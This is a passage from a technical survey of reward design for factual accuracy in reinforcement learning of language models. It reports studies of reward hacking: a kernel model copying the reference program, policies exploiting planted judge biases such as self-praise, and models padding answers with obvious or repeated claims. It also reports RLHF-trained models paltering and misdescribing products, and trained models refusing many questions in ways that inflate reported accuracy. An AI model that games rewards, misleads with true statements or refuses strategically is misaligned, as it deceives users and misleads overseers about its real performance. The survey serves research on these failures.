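*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) extends the approach to other tasks that are hard to check. DeepSeek replaced reward models that output only a number with a language model that judges each attempt using rubrics. The judge is the policy itself, which reinforcement learning trains both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek describes the scores as highly robust, but a model that judges its own answers may overlook its own typical mistakes. Before Shao and colleagues rewarded honest self-assessment, for example, their proof writer tended to call its proofs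 correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

### Rewarding an answer only if nothing in it is false

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) propose an all-or-nothing reward for factual prose. A search system retrieves passages related to the answer, and a language model reads them with the question and the entire answer. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction between the answer and the passages, and 1 otherwise. Because this method doesn't split the answer into claims, training ran two to four times faster than with VeriScore as the reward.

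They trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, with three different rewards. In AlpacaEval, shown in the last column, a language model compares the trained model's answers to general requests with another model's answers.

| Reward during training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Incorrect short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Overall quality, rated from 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
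| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The all-or-nothing reward made the model more accurate without the loss of quality that VeriScore caused. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Almost all of that drop was in wrong claims, as the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

A similar reward led to a greater loss of correct content in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. Their system splits the answer into claims and gives a reward of 1 only if the reference material supports all of them, with small deductions for garbled text and thin content. On LongFact, a set of open-ended factual questions, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no false claim rose from 38% to 73%. But the average answer shrank from 22.6 claims to 14.7. At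 the reported accuracies, that means the number of correct claims fell from about 20 to 14. When the model answered from a supplied document, correct claims fell from about 7 to 4.

One likely reason for the difference is that most of the claims in the original biographies were false, whereas about 90% of the original claims on LongFact were true, so shortening the LongFact answers mostly removed correct information. Another likely reason is that Chen, Asai and colleagues penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and Wang, Yang and colleagues did not. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened this penalty in a separate test, their model also wrote short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty's weight prevented this. The penalty, rather than the reward for truth, seems to have kept the answers informative.

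An answer of "I don't know" contains no errors, so it earns the full reward under Chen, Asai and colleagues' method. After training, their model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Refusals can also inflate reported results. Wang, Yang and colleagues report that the share of fully correct biographies rose from 5% to 44%, but they count a refusal as correct, and the trained model refused about 30% of requests.

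It is unclear how much the all-or-nothing form itself contributes. When Chen, Asai and colleagues had the same judge rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the policy learned to raise its score by using styles that the judge scored higher. Wang, Yang and colleagues found little difference between their strict reward and one based on the share of supported claims, which did slightly better on claim-level accuracy. The large lead over VeriScore may therefore come as much from the judge's standard as from the all-or-nothing form, since the judge penalises only contradictions, not claims that the search fails to confirm.

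The drain cleaner answer shows what such a reward misses. It earns 1 as written, and still earns 1 if it repeats the sentence about flushing three times or drops the warning about toxic gas. With the contradictory instruction to rinse after five minutes, it loses the reward only if a retrieved passage conflicts with one of the two waiting times, because the judge checks whether the answer contradicts the passages, not whether it contradicts itself. The judge has the whole text, so it can detect that the flushing has been moved to the front, but only if a passage gives the right order.

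### When a strict reward teaches nothing

Suppose an answer contains 50 claims and each is right with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If an answer is rewarded only when every claim is correct, a model that gets 98% of its claims right would earn nothing for almost two out of three 50-claim answers. Cutting the answer to 25 claims would raise its chance of a reward to 60%, so this strict reward favours short answers for the same reason that the product of step scores does. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice errors tend to cluster, so fully correct answers are somewhat more common.

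Rare rewards also slow down learning, because GRPO reinforces answer i in proportion to its advantage within its group. For rewards r_1, …, r_n, this is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.

If every answer in the group earns 0, or every answer earns 1, each reward equals the mean and there is nothing to reinforce. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software has to set the advantages to zero instead of dividing by it.) The table shows how often a group of 16 answers, with 50 claims each, would earn no reward.

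| Accuracy of each claim | Chance that all 50 claims are right | Chance that all 16 answers earn 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | Less than 0.1% |
| 95% | 8% | 28% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 92% |

A strict reward can therefore work for a model that is already very accurate, because almost every group will contain both successes and failures. At 90% accuracy, it wastes most of the computation, while a reward for the share of correct claims could still score an answer with 46 correct claims above one with 44.

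Developers usually deal with this by choosing which problems to train on. For part of their training data, Wang, Yang and colleagues kept only questions that the original model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. This saves computation but discards the problems that the model most needs to learn to solve.

When honest success is rare, cheating may also be the only behaviour that earns a reward. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. An early, weaker model often copied or called the reference program it was supposed to replace. Its honest attempts failed, so the answers that cheated were probably the only ones in their group to earn a reward, and the formula above gave them a large advantage. The developers switched to a stronger model, but it found subtler shortcuts, such as optimising the easy operations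 and leaving the computationally heavy ones untouched. They then tightened the checks.

### What judges of whole answers favour

A judge that reads the whole answer has more information, but irrelevant features of the answer can also influence the score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by adding known biases to a reward. One judge scored answers against a rubric. A second added 0.5 whenever it detected a chosen habit: using particular words, following a particular format, including a blessing, or praising the answer itself. Because the two scores were separate, the team could track the rubric score while training the policy on the total.

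In six of eight runs, the policy learned the habit, and the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, training without added bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The policy learned habits sooner if they already tended to occur in good answers. On a set of instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the bonus for particular words after 116 training steps and the bonus for self-praise after 478.

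A second judge may not detect the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the model trained on instruction-following tasks with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the one trained without any bonus scored 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that this evaluator shares some of the preferences their policies learned to exploit. They chose the size of the bonuses, so their results show what a bias can do in training but not how strong it is in ordinary judges.

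Similar biases have appeared in experiments where nobody planted them. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected a factual error in a detailed answer, their judge of overall quality raised its score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Training a model with this judge's scores as the reward increased the share of false claims, as the earlier table shows. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small Qwen model judged solutions to GSM8K problems. Its scores rose sharply because the policy had learned to add brackets and HTML tags, while the policy's true accuracy peaked early.

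To guard against the familiar length bias, DeepSeek made the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the data used to train its helpfulness model. It also randomised which answer came first in each comparison, since a judge may favour one position. More recently, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which known ways of fooling a judge a policy will exploit, so that developers can screen their judges before training begins.

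### Rewarding the whole and its parts

Some methods judge the whole answer but still give partial credit. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write olympiad proofs, starting from examples written by DeepSeekMath-V2. Each problem has its own 7-point grading scheme. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for proving that a sequence is bounded and 2 for proving that it eventually repeats. It also lists claims that earn no points and caps one incomplete argument at 5. A judge reads the whole proof and returns a single grade.

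This makes the reward less sparse than a pass-or-fail grade. With 16 attempts per problem, only 2–3% of problems had no successful attempt, although Qu and colleagues had already removed those that the original model never solved. The cap also lets a flaw in one part limit the credit for the others, which a plain sum cannot do. The trained model scored 40% on a benchmark of olympiad proofs, and 57% when it could reason at much greater length.

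*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the whole answer and its parts separately. The model receives a set of premises and decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown. It first writes a line of reasoning for each possibility and supports the ones for true and false with formal proofs that a program called Lean can check. A global reward depends on the final answer and the format. Each line of reasoning also earns a local reward for reaching the right conclusion, for a valid proof where one applies, and for agreeing with the proof result and the final answer.

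The training algorithm turns both kinds of reward into advantages by comparing answers within a group. For a word t in line of reasoning r, the combined advantage is

A_t = A_global + λ A_r,

where λ is a weight. The global advantage applies to the entire answer, while each local advantage applies only to its own line of reasoning. A sound proof in an answer with the wrong conclusion can therefore still receive some credit. Padding is less of a risk than with summed step scores, because there are always three lines of reasoning, however much the model writes. The reward for agreement also addresses the fault in the film example, where the answer contradicted sound reasoning.

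On six tests of logical reasoning, the method beat the strongest alternatives by an average of 1.83% with Qwen3-8B, 6.39% with Qwen3-4B and 5.00% with Llama-3.1-8B. The full system also uses Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs when it answers a question, so these gains do not come from the mixed reward alone.

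## Whether true statements can add up to a misleading answer

Most of the rewards described so far penalise statements that are false, unsupported or contradictory. An answer can avoid all three faults and still leave the reader with a false belief. This is the hardest case for any method that checks pieces, because true claims cannot contradict each other, so even comparing them in pairs or all at once finds nothing wrong.

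### What readers add to the words

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) how people learn more from a remark than its words state. They assume that the speaker is cooperating, which for Grice meant following four maxims:

- **Quality:** say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- **Quantity:** say as much as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
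- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners infer whatever else must be true if the speaker is following Grice's conversational maxims. Grice called a message conveyed this way an implicature. A speaker can create a false implicature using only true statements.

The order in which events are told can suggest that one caused another. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If a summary mentions the date with John before the violence, readers who expect events to be told in order will conclude that the date provoked the violence.

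True statements can mislead when a relevant fact is left out. "The school gave every pupil a tablet, and its exam results rose" is misleading if the school also introduced an entrance exam that year. *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a theoretical study, shows that people who never learn of a relevant variable can believe in a causal link that does not exist, even though their explanation fits all the data they have.

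A true reply can also imply a false answer. For example, a buyer asks whether a house has ever flooded. The cellar floods every winter, but the seller says only that it stayed dry all summer. The buyer takes this as a "no", because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant.

The seller is paltering, which Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues define in *Artful Paltering* (2017) as actively using truthful statements to create a misleading impression. They distinguish it from lying by omission, where the speaker stays silent. In their negotiation experiments, palterers tended to get better deals than honest negotiators but risked a breakdown in talks and damage to their reputations. Palterers judged their behaviour by whether their statements were true, while the people they misled judged it by the impression those statements gave.

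Claim-by-claim checking applies the palterer's standard. It enforces the maxim of Quality, while readers rely on all four.

### Keeping the truth and losing the inference

Splitting an answer into claims can fully preserve its truth. If every claim is true, so is everything that logically follows from the claims. But an implicature does not logically follow. The seller could have said "The cellar stayed dry all summer, but it floods every winter" without contradiction. A system that extracts only what the text states is therefore right to leave the implicature out, but the checker then never assesses the belief the reader forms.

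Two answers can contain the same claims and still lead a reader to different conclusions. If the scores for individual claims don't capture that difference, no rule for combining them can recover it.

One partial fix is for the designer to extract the implied conclusion as another claim. A checker with the source could then reject "The outing provoked the violence", and the most promising methods below do something similar. But a model must first work out what readers will conclude, which depends on the question and on what they already know. The possible conclusions vary widely. In *RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading public messages, the category "unsupported inference" covers causal conclusions, evaluations, predictions and generalisations, even when the underlying statements are accurate.

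Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and found none that formally specifies even how to write a claim in checkable form. Replacing "she" with a name makes a claim readable by itself, but does not settle which population, period or measure the claim is about. For example, a sentence about unemployment can be true of the official rate but mislead readers about how many people are without work.

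### A benchmark made of true events in the wrong order

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie to test whether evaluators detect a misleading order. It has 1,303 items, each consisting of a source text, a correct summary and several misleading ones. About half of the sources are transcripts of television series, and the rest are literary texts. The team produced the misleading summaries in three steps:

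1. GPT-4o-mini split the correct summary into a list of events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the list by a set amount.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time as if it had happened after the previous ones.

The difficulty depends on the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. This share is 80–90% at the easy level, 55–65% at medium, 30–40% at hard and 5–15% at extreme. A summary with ten events has 45 pairs, so an extreme version reverses only three to six of them.

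People checked the misleading summaries for 50 of the items. At every level, at least 96% had a different meaning from the correct summary, and at least 98% contained the same events. Each summary also has a paraphrase that uses another narrative technique, such as a flashback. This matters because a summary can mention events out of order, or even begin with the ending, as long as it makes clear what happened first.

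The measure is AUC, the probability that an evaluator gives a randomly chosen correct summary a higher score than a randomly chosen misleading one, with ties counting as half. The table shows it as a percentage, so guessing scores 50.

| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
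| Qwen-3-32B, judging the whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

A correct summary and its misleading version describe the same events, so FActScore splits them into nearly the same claims. Its checker compares each claim with the source separately and finds the event there, so both summaries get nearly the same score, apart from random variation in the splitting and checking. A more accurate checker would not help. If it made no mistakes, it would give every version 100%, and the AUC would be exactly 50.

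This assumes that the claims lose their connection to the other events. If a claim reads "Mike attacked Amy after she went out with John", a checker can reject it. Sentences are more likely than atomic claims to keep a word like "after". Zheng and colleagues suggest that AlignScore did slightly better because its pieces are larger.

Judging the whole text worked better, but an AUC of 64 is still poor. GPT-4o-mini, the best of these judges, did much worse when the misleading version reversed only a few pairs. Small models did no better than guessing even with the whole text, and the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 50.90.

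The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and there seem to be no published MontageLie results for 2026 models. This matters much more for the whole-text scores than for FActScore's, because a stronger model may well be better at following a story, while a stronger checker inside FActScore would still compare each event with the source separately. The benchmark is also limited to English. The model that wrote the misleading summaries was the best whole-text judge, so the scores may partly reflect that model's style.

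### What a check on order adds

DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a remedy, keeps claim-by-claim checking and adds a comparison of order. It separates events from descriptions, such as the fact that octopuses have three hearts. After checking every claim against the source, it has a language model arrange the correct events twice, once as the source orders them and once as the answer does. The score is

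DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D,

where S_E is the share of events that are correct, S_D is the share of descriptions that are correct, and α is the share of all claims that are events. S_EO is the share of event pairs that have the same order in both lists.

The drain cleaner answer shows the effect. Suppose a source supports all four sentences and gives the instructions in the right order. If the three instructions count as events and the warning as a description, the original answer scores 1. Moving the flushing to the front reverses two of the three pairs of instructions, so S_EO is 1/3 and the score falls to

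0.75 × 1 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5.

If the answer drops the warning instead, it still scores 1. Like factual precision, DoveScore measures only what the answer contains.

On MontageLie, DoveScore averaged 14.8 points higher than FActScore when both used the same language model, and 8.6 points higher than AlignScore, the best earlier method that checks a text piece by piece. But it beat GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text by only one point, and at the extreme level it did slightly worse than both whole-text judges in the table. Its main advantage over them is that it records which claims failed and how the order differed.

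DoveScore also gives every reversed pair the same weight. In a summary of six events, swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair out of 15 and lowers the score by less than 7%, even if the swap makes the victim seem responsible for the attack. A false "because" between two events in the right order doesn't lower the score if the splitting step drops it, and misleading emphasis doesn't lower it either.

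### When the missing fact changes the picture

Checking for misleading selection is harder, because the evidence is outside the answer. Professional fact-checkers have long dealt with this problem. The American organisation PolitiFact, for example, rates a claim "true" only if it is accurate and omits nothing significant.

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) uses PolitiFact's ratings to build PolitiFact-Hidden, a collection of 14,994 political claims. The paper defines a half-truth as an accurate claim that leaves out "critical hidden evidence", meaning information that would make the claim's implied message significantly more or less plausible.

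In one example, a politician says that unemployment has fallen to its lowest level in half a century and that this shows the government's policies are working. Official statistics confirm the 3.5% rate. The politician does not mention that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, or that the figure no longer counted many discouraged workers. The statement also omits strong job growth in hospitality and retail, but that growth does not undermine its message.

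A reward can't detect a half-truth by counting missing facts. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which studies how groups of language models lose information during discussion, points out that losing a caveat or a piece of counter-evidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even if there are many of them.

Tang and colleagues built a system called TRACER to find the omissions that matter. It works in three stages:

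1. A model sorts the evidence into what the claim presents and what it leaves out.
2. A language model states the message that the claim implies.
3. The system identifies assumptions on which the message depends and tests whether the message would still hold if each one were false. Omitted evidence is critical if it bears on an assumption that the message needs.

TRACER then reconsiders the original verdict. This puts the defender's reply into practice, because the implied message becomes something that the system checks.

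Adding TRACER to an existing fact-checker called HiSS raised the share of half-truths it detected from 37.9% to 66.8%, and its F1 for half-truths from 44.4 to 60.5. Precision hardly changed, at 55.3%, which means PolitiFact had given a different rating to about 45% of the claims the combined system labelled half-true. Training that penalized answers based on these labels would therefore often penalize the wrong ones.

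The test was also easier than scoring answers for a reward would be, because the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, where people had already found the missing context. The categories do not cleanly isolate true but misleading claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) gives PolitiFact's scale, on which a "half true" claim is only partially accurate, and a "mostly false" claim contains some truth but omits critical facts that would give a different impression. Tang and colleagues counted "mostly false" claims as false, although that definition also covers claims that mislead by omission.

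Once a system finds the missing fact, the repair can be simple. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studied news previews that mislead by omission and found that adding the missing background or condition was often enough to prevent the wrong inference. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a detector that writes out the missing fact instead of only marking that something is absent. Both approaches need a fuller account to compare against, which a model answering an open question may not have.

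### When the judge is misled too

A judge that reads the whole answer can also draw the false conclusion itself. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) formally describes how fragments of evidence that each agree with the facts can together make a false explanation seem more probable than the true one.

In a later, larger study, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (November 2026), Hu, He and colleagues tested 14 models as analysts of a simulated social media feed. The posts were truthful reports about six real news events, arranged to suggest one of 1,090 rumours without presenting it as fact. Each model first wrote its own conclusions, then answered whether the feed supported the rumour.

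The proprietary models accepted the rumours in 74.4% of cases on average, and the open models in 70.3%. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the scene when the *Charlie Hebdo* attack began and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, which no post had established.

Reviewing the conclusions did not solve the problem. When five analysts voted, the majority still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate judge that received the feed and all five reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The analysts' agreement was not independent confirmation, because they had all read the same posts.

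The newest model in the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 2025, accepted 42.4% of the rumours, compared with 91.5% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. This suggests that newer models may be harder to mislead, but none of the 14 models dates from 2026. The figures don't show how often ordinary answers mislead, because the feeds were designed to mislead. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than known to be false, so a model that accepted one went beyond the evidence but may have been right.

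Hu and colleagues then tested a safeguard. Another model checked whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the rumour. The analyst received a warning if the feed strongly suggested the rumour but no single post established it. Across four models, decisions became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate.

Part of this gain may come from general caution. The analysts with the safeguard could also answer "uncertain", which counted as rejecting the claim. Of the 238 claims in this test, 158 were rumours, so an analyst that never accepted anything would have scored 66%. The best result with the safeguard was 76.8%.

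The check also missed support for many true claims. It found a post that directly established the claim in only 38.8% of the feeds about true claims, compared with 6.3% of the feeds about rumours. A reward that required such a post would also penalise most of the true conclusions, including those that follow only from several posts together.

### From evaluators to training

These results show that evaluators often fail to detect misleading answers and that FActScore's failure on reordered events comes from its method, but not that rewarding true claims teaches a model to mislead. No published experiment appears to have rewarded a model for the truth of each claim and then measured whether it ordered, selected or framed claims more misleadingly.

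Evaluations of such training usually don't measure whether an answer is misleading as a whole. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, trains on claim-level factuality and reports how many relevant facts an answer includes, what share of its claims the evidence supports, and how often a judge prefers it. The judge's preference could reflect misleading framing, but only if the judge notices it.

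There is better evidence that models can mislead with true statements when their instructions favour it. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios for *JANUS* in which someone faces a decision, with three facts in favour and three against. Each of 12 model configurations summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal such as increasing enrolment, but was never told to deceive.

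When given a goal, the models still included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, but presented them differently. In a pair with one fact of each kind, the chance that the favourable fact came first rose by about 11 percentage points on average. Every model's wording also became more favourable. One summary of an insurance plan described a maximum yearly cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900" and the exclusion of most out-of-network care as an "emergency safety net".

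Two annotators compared the summaries without knowing which instructions the model had received. They rated the goal-driven summary as more misleading in 56% of judgments on the 25 pairs with the largest measured distortion, compared with 14% on the 25 pairs with the smallest. The models included GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4, so the problem is not confined to old systems. However, the two versions of GPT-5.4 had the lowest average distortion.

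A claim checker would miss most of these changes, and so would a test of whether the answer mentions every fact. The claim checker could catch a few, such as the insurance summary's added claim that the exclusion kept premiums low, which the supplied facts did not support.

The closest evidence about training comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which studied small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In a simulated shop, the assistant had product information that the customer did not. When that information showed that a product lacked the requested feature, Llama-3-8b described the product as having it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, also became more frequent and more harmful.

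This supports the idea that training can encourage misleading truths, but the training rewarded satisfaction and also produced plain falsehoods. The labels for paltering are also uncertain, because people often disagree about them. Human agreement on the study's categories was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward for not misleading people would have to rely on similar judgments.

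The form of the reward suggests that some kinds of misleading answer are a greater risk than others. As in the drain cleaner example, a reward for factual precision does not depend on the order of the statements, but it can be higher when a warning is left out. Combining it with a reward for user satisfaction could be worse, because the precision reward would penalise false claims about a product while the satisfaction reward would still favour a sale. True but misleading statements would score well on both.

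Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model with a reward for satisfaction alone and another with a reward for both satisfaction and the truth of each claim, then comparing the two on scenarios like those in JANUS. If the second copy made fewer false claims than the first but used misleading framing more often, the truth reward would have changed the form of the deception without removing it.

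## How rewards for true claims lead to repetition, padding and omission

Rewarding true claims also encourages simpler faults than misleading the reader, and researchers have studied these faults in training. A model can raise its factual precision without knowing more, by adding claims that are almost certainly true or by leaving out claims that might be false.

### How one more claim changes the score

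Suppose an answer makes ten claims and eight are true, so its precision is 80%. If the model repeats one of the true claims ten more times, 18 of 20 claims are true and the precision is 90%. Thirty extra copies would raise it to 95%, and 190 to 99%. The answer would still contain both errors, and the reader would learn nothing new from the copies.

More generally, suppose an answer has T claims, of which F are true, so its precision is P = F/T. If the model adds a claim that is true with probability p, the expected change in precision is

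(F + p)/(T + 1) − F/T = (p − P)/(T + 1).

A new claim therefore raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be true than the answer's average claim, regardless of how useful it is. In the ten-claim answer, adding an important warning that is 75% likely to be true lowers the expected score, while adding a trivial claim that is certain to be true, such as that the subject of a biography was born, raises it.

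The expected precision of an answer is the average probability that its claims are true, so it can't exceed the probability of the safest claim. The best strategy is therefore to state only that claim, once or many times. If it is true, the answer scores 100%, the same as an answer with fifty claims that are all correct.

Designers often add a penalty for short answers. This removes the reason to stop after one claim, but the model can lengthen its answer with other safe claims.

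### Filtering out the obvious and the repeated

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model can gain by padding. When they asked a chatbot for obvious and repetitive facts about the footballer Adil Rami, it wrote that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and is a player in a football league.

They then trained two models, Mistral-7B and the much smaller GPT-2, to write this way without being asked. One copy of each model learned to state the obvious, and another learned to repeat easy facts and list alternatives for uncertain ones. The table shows the precision of the copies' biographies before and after Jiang and colleagues applied their remedy, a filter called Core.

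| Model | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher by stating the obvious than Mistral did by writing ordinary biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model must first produce at least one true fact about a person to repeat.

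Core works between the splitting of the answer and the checking of its claims. It selects the claims that are worth checking, and only those count towards precision. For claims s_1, …, s_N, let x_i be 1 if the filter keeps claim i and 0 if it drops it. The filter chooses the values that

maximise Σ_i w_i x_i, subject to x_i + x_j ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse.

The constraint rules out keeping two claims if one follows from the other. Copies of a claim entail each other, so only one is kept, and the score of the answer with ten added copies goes back to 80%. A second constraint requires a minimum share of the kept claims to follow from the sentences they came from, because splitting an answer into claims sometimes distorts its meaning.

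The weight w_i measures how informative a claim is. The designer lists statements H that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes", and the weight is

w_i = −log P(s_i | H),

where P is the probability that the claim is true given those statements. A claim with a probability of 98% has a weight of about 0.02, and one with a probability of 5% has a weight of about 3. Subtracting a small constant from every weight makes those of the most obvious claims negative, so the filter drops them.

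The weights also determine which version of a claim Core keeps. From a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, a splitter might extract that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was the Command Module Pilot, and that he was a pilot. Core keeps the first, the most informative. It can also stop a model from gaining credit by listing every possibility. If an answer states that a coin landed both heads and tails, checking the two halves separately gives a precision of 50%. Core keeps only the combined claim, which is false, so the precision is 0%.

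In another test, Jiang and colleagues put errors into accurate biographies and then added sentences from the models trained to pad. With enough padding, the damaged biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never when scored with Core.

The filter can also lower the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, where the team used SAFE as the base measure, those scores fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Scores for answers that stated the obvious fell much further, from 83.6% to 4.2%.

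Core does not prevent omission, because an answer consisting of one informative true claim still scores 100%. It also treats any claim that is hard to guess as informative, even if it isn't useful, such as a footballer's shoe size. A designer can address this by multiplying each claim's weight by a yes-or-no judgment of relevance.

### Phrases that raise a score without adding a fact

Padding doesn't have to be true to be rewarded. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) looked for phrases that were common in summaries with high factuality scores. They tested one of these, "the document discusses", on tools that score how well a summary agrees with its source.

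In one example, a tool called MiniCheck gave a score of 0.005 to the claim that water has a "structural memory". Adding the unfinished sentence "The document discusses" raised the score to 0.49. Ramprasad and Wallace chose this example because it was striking, but across four of the tools, adding a stock phrase raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting real errors did.

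Dilution could explain part of this for tools that score sentences separately and combine the results, but not why the phrase on its own scored over 0.2 higher than real summaries. In that case the scorer itself was wrong, and changing how sentence scores are combined would not help.

GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, gave nearly the same scores when Ramprasad and Wallace added the phrases. But it sometimes used information from its training instead of the source. When the source contained false information, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

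### What models learn when precision is the reward

In most of these tests, people designed the padding. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports shortcuts that models learned when VeriScore's precision was the reward in reinforcement learning. One was to write much shorter and less detailed answers.

Adding a reward for detail led to a different shortcut. In an early experiment, the team asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could provide information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer did not mention that Wildes is best known for fighting John Lennon's deportation from the United States.

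Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms. For an answer y to a question x, with F supported claims out of T, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · 1[y is better than a reference answer].

The first term is a slightly altered precision, and the second rewards detail. The third is meant to capture relevance and general quality. To compute it, a language model compares the whole answer with one that the original model wrote. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

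They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of this reward. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
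| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points but made the answers worse overall. Adding a reward for detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but led to the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that the model had inflated both figures with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

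Adding a relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by only 1.6 points and raised the win rate to 54.4%. Judging the whole answer therefore reduced the padding, without a better check of individual claims. The relevance term could not fully offset a heavy weight on detail, however. When that weight, λ, was 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than before training, but the win rate fell to 45.7%.

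The precision-only model's supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 in the table, so it did not write less. One possible reason is the "+ 1" in the first term, which prevents division by zero but also has the effect of adding one false claim to every answer. A single correct claim scores only 0.5, while fifty score 0.98, so the model gains by adding safe claims. The loss of detail did appear in an earlier stage of training, when learning to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each question reduced the model's supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

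Language models produced all these measurements because having people check long answers was too expensive. But the judge that compared answers during training was a different model from GPT-4o, so the higher win rate is not just a result of learning one judge's preferences.

### Why omissions are harder to score than errors

A checker can test a claim for errors by comparing it with a source, but finding an omission requires knowing what the answer should have contained. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider it practically impossible to compile a definitive list of the facts an answer should include. The right list depends on the question, how much detail the reader wants and what they already know.

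Even with a list, matching it to the answer can be difficult. *LongRecall* (2025) defines recall as the share of reference facts that one or more of the answer's facts cover. For a set of reference facts R and a set of answer facts G, this is

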